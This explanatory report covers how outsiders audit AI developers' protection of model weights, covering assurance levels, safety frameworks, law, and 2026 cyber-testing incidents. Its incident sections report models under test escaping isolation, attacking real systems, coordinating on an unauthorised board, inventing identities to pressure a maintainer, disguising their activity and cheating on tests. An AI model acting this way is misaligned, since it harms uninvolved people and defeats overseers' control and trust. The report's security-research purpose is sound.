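The auditor then inspects the controls by reading policies, system settings and access logs, interviewing staff, and comparing the findings with the measures that the chosen level requires. After that, a red team tries to get the weights out. It can use a harmless file of the same size instead, so that the test doesn't create another copy of the weights.

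Finally, the auditor reports the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the conditions under which they hold. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail.

### Whether a control exists and whether it works

Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every access to the weights. An auditor can confirm that this rule exists by reading the policy, but has to check records of actual accesses to learn whether staff follow it. If staff skipped the second approval 5 percent of the time, a random sample of 50 accesses would have an 8 percent chance of showing no violations (0.95^50). A sample of 100 would reduce that chance to 0.6 percent.

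Even a perfect log records only the accesses that went through the approval system. An intruder who reads the weights from an inference server's memory bypasses that system and leaves no entry. Of these checks, only the red team's attempt would reveal such a route.

A red team has time to try only a few of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists, and it is unlikely to bribe a real employee or plant a spy for two years. The auditor has to rely mostly on inspection for those routes. A developer that publishes only a successful red-team exercise has therefore left out most of the attack vectors, though publishing only a list of controls is the easier half of the job.

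### How far to trust an audit

The confidence an audit deserves also depends on how much the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade that confidence. RAND's security levels (SLs) grade the defences themselves, so a company could have SL4 defences but an audit too weak to establish this, or an excellent audit establishing that it has reached only SL2.

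At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors get more confidential access, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

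The possibility of deception is a particular problem in audits of weight security, because an auditor can examine every server the company discloses without learning about one it has left out. Until auditors can check for undisclosed servers themselves, even a careful report will depend on the company listing its servers honestly.

Developers who choose and pay their auditors can also pick lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain business from these proposals. The ideas still merit consideration because most of them come from industries with long experience of audits.

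### What developers promise and what they have shown

Of the developers, Anthropic has published the most material to check. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard meant to keep weights from "being illicitly obtained". The standard covered most attackers but excluded states that target the company specifically, so it did not cover an OC5 operation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for regular risk reports, redactions and external reviews. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer. However, reviewers judge a report's argument and evidence, and don't have to test the company's security by attacking it.

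According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One reason is RAND's conclusion that companies can't yet robustly protect weights against states without help from national security agencies. The separation is realistic, but it means outsiders can't hold Anthropic alone to the more demanding measures.

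*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a control from RAND's SL4 list that lets machines run only approved programs. The risk report also describes limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces them through the network, while SL4 would require enforcing them in hardware. These details support an estimate above SL3 on a few measures. However, they are the company's own description and don't include the results of any attempt to steal the weights.

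Anthropic does report progress on other kinds of testing. Its *Previous goals* marks an internal red-teaming goal on misuse as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. Outsiders would learn more from a similar entry for theft, with the attacker's resources and the outcome, than from another list of controls.

OpenAI's main commitment is in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds. As quoted in the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the framework requires OpenAI to add extra controls, including security measures, while it is still developing any model that has reached "Critical" capability or is expected to, even if it never releases the model. This commitment now applies, because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).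 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written months before that rating, found the details of the extra controls vague or missing, so it would be hard to tell from the framework alone whether OpenAI has kept its commitment.

Other developers' 2025 policies also vary in precision. Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for some dangerous abilities, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta promised to protect its highest-risk models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind's recommendation is the easiest to audit because RAND lists measures for each level. Meta's promise would be very hard to break because the company could argue that almost any missing control was impracticable.

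The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so for those models theft matters only before release. Their unreleased models and training methods still need protection. If an open-weight developer fails an audit of its internal security, the weaknesses could therefore expose only what it already planned to publish, or they could expose a training method worth more than the model.

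### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much these policies commit companies to do. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent.

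The study looks for security thresholds that pair a measurable sign of danger with the level of protection a framework should require once a model shows it. A good threshold for weights might require them to withstand an OC4 attacker if the model can find and exploit flaws in hardened networks. The company should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't reach that level of protection.

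Stelling and colleagues assess these pairs under risk analysis, and the promised protections under risk treatment.

| Area | Median score | Score if one company combined the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment, including protection against theft | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

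Even a company that matched the best competitor on every point would fall well short of the standard on thresholds, further than in any other area. But the scores in both of these areas also cover things like safeguards against misuse, so they don't measure weight security alone.

The reasons for the low scores do apply to weights. Many frameworks define danger with words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Companies often promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. They also use phrases such as "may consider", which an auditor can't find them in breach of. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

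The study scored documents, and its authors acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice. A company with excellent security but a short, vague policy would score badly, while one whose staff ignored a detailed policy would score well. Anthropic's 34 percent, the highest score, therefore means that outsiders would have trouble holding even the best scorer to its commitments, not that its weights are only a third as safe as they should be.

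### What the law requires

Two sets of rules make these policies more than voluntary statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a security level or require an outside break-in test.

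A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

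Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks each signatory to define a security goal that names the attackers its defences should withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It also lists ways to check the defences, such as regular security reviews and red teaming. This is closer to an audit than anything in SB 53, because testers can measure the defences against the named attackers. But each company sets its own goal, and may do its own testing if it has the expertise.

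The EU Code and SB 53 also have different rules for reporting theft. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within days. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that American law should treat any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. That would close the gap for thefts that developers notice.

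### The record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some 30 governments, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks by 2024, but these didn't require a break-in. In RAND's clearest case, Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and someone with access passed them on. The Mistral leak also came from someone the company had given access to.

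The finding still appears to hold in early December 2026. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview used the model without taking its weights. Another recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether weights were stolen. In October, criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they stole billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. Later that month, attackers went through an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could cover almost anything, including customised models, but it does not confirm that weights were stolen.

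A developer's lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a theft is publicly confirmed only if the developer detects it and someone discloses it. The leaks that RAND counted became known because someone circulated the files. A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and a developer that detected it might stay silent to protect its reputation.

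The formula for a failed security test, from the discussion of red teaming, also applies to the absence of any confirmed theft. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a thief has taken at least one leading model, and a 10 percent chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. The absence of a confirmed case then lowers the first estimate only to 28 percent. If the chance of the public learning were 80 percent, the estimate would fall to 8 percent. RAND's evidence that long intrusions often go undiscovered for years suggests that 10 percent is closer to the truth than 80 percent, at least for thefts by states.

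### How AI attackers raise the bar

All of these standards date from a time when skilled attacks on networks required skilled people. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results that cast doubt on whether this is still true. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network built for testers to attack) that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

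Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in, so the models had to find their own route without human help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the network's designers analysed likely threats and put the design through a security review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

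| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed even its much weaker range, The Last Ones, until Mythos Preview did, a result AISI reported in April. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

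Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break this network reliably. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. But every run attacked the same network, so the results don't show how often it would succeed against other networks.

Zero Energy also differed from a developer's real systems in ways that made it easier to attack. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, which Thesis9 rightly treats as a major limitation, and it was smaller than most company networks. A thief who wants weights also has to move terabytes of data past transfer limits and alarms, and AISI's results do not measure that.

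A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they began as attackers who already had a foothold, so the result is much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. The mistake matters less for an audit at SL3 or above, because RAND advises those defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

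At $168 a run, even an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five attempts. RAND's classes assume that attackers pay roughly human prices for skill, so cheap AI could make a poorly funded attacker far more capable than its class suggests. But AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to vetted security users, so an amateur would need a jailbreak, a stolen login or an unprotected model of similar ability.

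The speed of the change may be the bigger problem for auditors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run in AISI's November tests. A developer that passed an annual audit in the summer against the best AI attacker then available would have been relying on an outdated result by autumn. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a jump this large should be a reason to retest immediately. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) likewise argues that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

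Auditors can use the same models. UK AISI used AI agents to test its own cloud systems for a limited time. They found configuration mistakes, and UK AISI used these findings to improve its defences. The agents gave clearer and more useful results when people put more effort into directing them. A developer could run such tests after every major change to its systems, which would be far too expensive with human teams alone.

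The attacker might also be one of the developer's own models. OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). An audit that treats only employees and contractors as insiders is therefore incomplete.

### Protecting the know-how behind the weights

A developer can keep its weights safe and still lose the methods it used to produce them. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights. They are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed halved about every eight months. Two years' worth of stolen insights could therefore let a rival train a comparable model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

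In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. To protect its insights, a company first has to protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of its methods, and then add further measures. The two levels can still differ, so a company that thinks spies are mainly after its models might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

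Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop insights from leaking, since an important one may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. An employee might unintentionally give away a method at a conference. The experts RAND consulted rated human routes, such as approaching staff, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each employee and each system holds only part of the whole. An auditor can check this by asking how many people could explain on their own how to build the company's best model. The measures at the first two levels resemble ordinary good practice in large companies. The third level adds formal classification of information and a programme against insider threats. The top two could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, intensive vetting, and restrictions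 on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

These restrictions would probably slow research, because people often solve problems by talking to colleagues outside their project. Researchers could also leave for a less restrictive employer and take the insights with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights should be protected this strictly. For most companies, level 3 seems a reasonable place to start, since its measures are compatible with running a normal business and would also help protect the weights.

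A break-in test is less informative about how well a developer protects its research insights than about how well it protects its weights. Testers have clearly succeeded if they copy a dummy weight file, but if they persuade an engineer to describe part of a method, the information may be very valuable or already published. The auditor would need a researcher who can judge its value, and would have to trust that researcher with it.

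### How much to publish

A full audit report would help a thief, because it might list the machines that hold the weights, the flaws that testers exploited, and the repairs the developer has not finished. Even a grade alone could do some harm if it showed that one developer's weights were easier to steal than the others'. Brundage and colleagues accept that many security details are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway.

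If developers keep their security completely secret, customers can't compare them, lawmakers can't tell whether they keep their promises, and those with poor security face little pressure to improve. Other people bear much of the harm if someone steals a dangerous model, so a developer's own interest in protecting its property may not lead it to spend enough on security.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The value of this compromise depends on what the summary contains. It could state the date and scope of the audit, the class of attacker the testers imitated, how much access and time they had, whether they got the stand-in file out, and how many serious weaknesses the company has since fixed. These details would do little to help an attacker break in, but they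 would let readers tell a two-week black-box test from a six-month attempt by a team that knew the system.

Who makes the redactions matters as much as how many there are. If the company decides, as Anthropic did with its August risk report, readers can't know whether a blacked-out caveat describes a route for attackers or an embarrassing weakness. An auditor who had seen the full text could say which without revealing the caveat.

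## The access testers need and the risks it creates

Auditors and red teams need access that ordinary customers do not have, but anything a developer gives a tester could be stolen from that tester. The clearest case of leaked weights that RAND describes began when Meta gave the weights to approved researchers. Another danger emerged in the summer of 2026, when models under test attacked real computers outside the test.

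Deeper access makes tests more productive, as it did for AISI and CAISI in 2025. A tester who can only send prompts may misunderstand why the model gave a particular answer.

### Why developers limit access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The paper draws on 39 experts, including some from the leading developers. Developers mainly fear that outside access will expose trade secrets, help competitors reverse-engineer a model, or let a criminal or a state tamper with it. There is no common standard for giving testers secure access, so each developer decides case by case, and some give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

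These are good reasons for caution, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can also use them as an excuse to limit access. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but doesn't define "sufficient".

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days. An expert can find a universal jailbreak in five days, but the developer then has little time to repair the safeguards and have them retested. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, which included repairs and retests, took about three months.

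### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues' matrix sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. They also propose protections, most of them grouped by risk.

| Risk | What could happen | Some of the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Sealed hardware; systems that block copying; session logs; screening of staff |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Sharing only what the test requires; reviewing patterns in the queries |
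| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | None listed separately |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | Time limits on red teaming; agreements on disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Vetting testers; a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information leaks by mistake | Secure storage; training; a duty to report incidents |
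| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login | Hardware security keys; checking the tester's own security first |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the test ends | Automatic expiry; checklists for closing accounts |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. A medium rating means the access helps substantially but is not the main route of attack.

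| What the tester can reach | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Jailbreak | Model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Model internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Model manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise |
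| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Model manipulation, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | Jailbreak |
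| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Model theft, model manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

The ratings come from research, public incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They measure how much each kind of access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. A developer therefore can't add them up to decide whether a test is worth the risk.

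The power to change a model's internals has the most high ratings, four, because a tester who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals or hide a backdoor that affects every later user. The paper lists no separate protections against manipulation, which is strange given this danger. Its advice to confine retraining to an isolated system, listed under jailbreaks, would help.

The row for tools and outside connections seems to understate the risk. It doesn't rate the risk of stolen credentials, although the paper says elsewhere that this access includes login tokens and carries that risk. The paper also focuses on human attackers and human error, and mostly sets aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months after it appeared, models under test used their tools and internet connections to attack outsiders.

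### Two testers

A developer might hire someone to attack a hosted model through an ordinary API account. The matrix lists a high risk of jailbreaks for this tester. Since the tester is hired to find them, the danger is that a method leaks before the developer has fixed the weakness. The developer and tester should therefore agree in advance on who may see the results and when. The tester could also collect answers for distillation, which the developer can discourage by reviewing the queries and limiting their number.

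Every customer already poses most of these risks. A tester's account adds to them mainly if the developer exempts it from bans or usage limits, because someone who stole the login could then work on a jailbreak for weeks without losing access. The account should therefore require a hardware key to log in and expire on the last day of the test.

A second tester gets the same model without its safeguards, to measure how much harm it could do. This tester also only sends prompts and reads answers, so both testers fall in the same row of the matrix, with a medium rating for weaponisation. That rating seems too low for the unprotected model. A thief with the second tester's login needs no jailbreak, so the risk should be high by RUSI's own definition.

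The developer can reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the model on its own servers, vetting the people who use it, recording every session, and switching off only the safeguards that the test concerns. A tester measuring the model's hacking skill, for example, does not need unrestricted answers about biology. If the tester needs the weights themselves, theft becomes the main danger, and the developer should provide the weights inside a system that does not allow copying.

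### When the model under test attacks outsiders

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents in which models acted against real systems during tests of their hacking ability. No outsider had hijacked the models, which were running with some or all of their cyber safeguards reduced or switched off.

The first involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, in an environment meant to be isolated. The models broke out. Axios reports that they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and further security flaws to get into part of Hugging Face's live systems.

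The attack lasted several days. OpenAI's agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's supervision of the test therefore failed, as well as the test's isolation.

OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and promised to improve its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed these steps but thought OpenAI had reflected too little on its decisions and safety culture. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safeguards hindered them, so they used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

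Anthropic's four cases all happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the partner's set-up presented the test to Claude as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in each case. Gooding's *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and compromised a security company.

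Anthropic notified everyone affected and searched its records for more cases. It found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed some tests that also had internet access. The fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The second search is fairly reassuring, but a developer that stopped after the first would have unknowingly published too low a number.

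A similar mistake occurred when Irregular, a company that tests hacking skills, was testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) says that the invented name of a target matched a real web address. Because the test was accidentally connected to the internet, a model broke into that website through a basic flaw and used login details it found there. By early August, Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests, notified those affected and added safeguards.

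### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It did not tell them to keep away from real people or systems while online.

Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It studied the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

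AISI's security staff noticed on July 28 that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says more bluntly that the actions "impacted real people and organizations".

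| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so they are weak evidence that Mythos 5 is much worse than the other models, even though it took unauthorised actions in 21 percent of its runs, against 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the unauthorised actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The other five models took no unauthorised actions, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

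The test was partly at fault, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. In other runs, the agent exceeded its limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task within them.

### What the incidents mean for security testing

The incidents show that an evaluation can harm people who never agreed to take part in it. They don't show that the models people normally use will attack strangers. The public versions have stronger safeguards, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

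Instructions are a poor safeguard. Telling Claude that it was in a simulation probably made matters worse, because a real company then looked like part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that it was in a test.

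In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A model that leaves the test environment can also spoil its result, because a score earned by copying answers from someone else's server doesn't measure whether the model could solve the task. Axios reports that every model in AISI's hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did before they accept a success.

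The risk depends on what the model can reach. A tester who asks a chat model forbidden questions may receive dangerous text, but the model cannot break into anything without tools. A red team that uses an agent to look for a way to reach a developer's weights creates a much greater risk, because the agent has hacking skills, real targets and perhaps real passwords. The team should set up the network to block every address that is not on the agreed list.

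### AISI's new rules for its tests

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On October 1 it announced that it had made three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes.

The first change is tighter control of internet access. AISI had already restricted connections in its other evaluations but not in its cyber ranges. Staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

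AISI also monitors evaluations as they run. In July, general security monitoring produced an alert only after data had left. The new monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the agreed scope as they happen.

The third change is to test design. AISI now assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limits in advance what the model could do outside it. AISI also checks that the task is described correctly and that the intended solution works.

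These checks reduce mistakes but do not eliminate them, as the configuration error in AISI's November tests on Zero Energy showed. Limits on the outside connection can contain such an error.

Tighter limits also make a test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look up known flaws, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers can partly make up for this by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the closed network.

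The Australian government has drawn similar lessons. Its November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends using passwords that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

### Researchers without a contract

Many useful findings come from independent researchers. They risk losing their accounts, because a researcher working on a jailbreak sets off the same flags as a criminal. They may also be in breach of contract, since a developer's terms of service usually forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. The law on jailbreaking a model through a valid account is much less clear than the law on breaking into servers, and that uncertainty alone can deter a student or a small research group.

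The rules can change quickly. OpenAI paid Xint for finding a way to extract hidden reasoning, then explicitly banned such attempts the following month, so anyone who wants to repeat that work should get permission first. But needing permission lets developers influence what researchers study. For example, Carlini and colleagues attacked only OpenAI's models because they couldn't get advance permission to attack any others.

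In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation, which is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith and follow agreed rules. To be useful, it has to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, since a ban can end a project in a day. RUSI's paper also recommends safe harbour provisions, but lists them among the terms of a contract between developer and tester, so they would not protect researchers who have no contract.

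A developer could let researchers register an account and a project, then continue to log flagged activity on the account without banning the researchers. Criminals would try to register too, so someone would have to check applicants. An independent body would be a better choice for this than the developer, which might turn away its critics. OpenAI already vets security specialists through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but this covers only cybersecurity.

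In return, researchers would follow rules on disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. This works well for ordinary software. For example, NVIDIA patched the Triton flaws within twelve weeks of Wiz's report.

Jailbreaks fit this procedure less well. One technique may work on several companies' models, as the attack by Panfilov and colleagues on hidden reasoning did, so telling a single developer leaves the others exposed. A developer may also be unable to fix a jailbreak completely, which makes it hard to say when publication is safe. If researchers wait for a complete fix, customers may never learn of the weakness. A fixed deadline for publication would prevent that, but the researcher would need to tell every affected developer at the start and publish the type of attack and its success rate without the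 working prompts.
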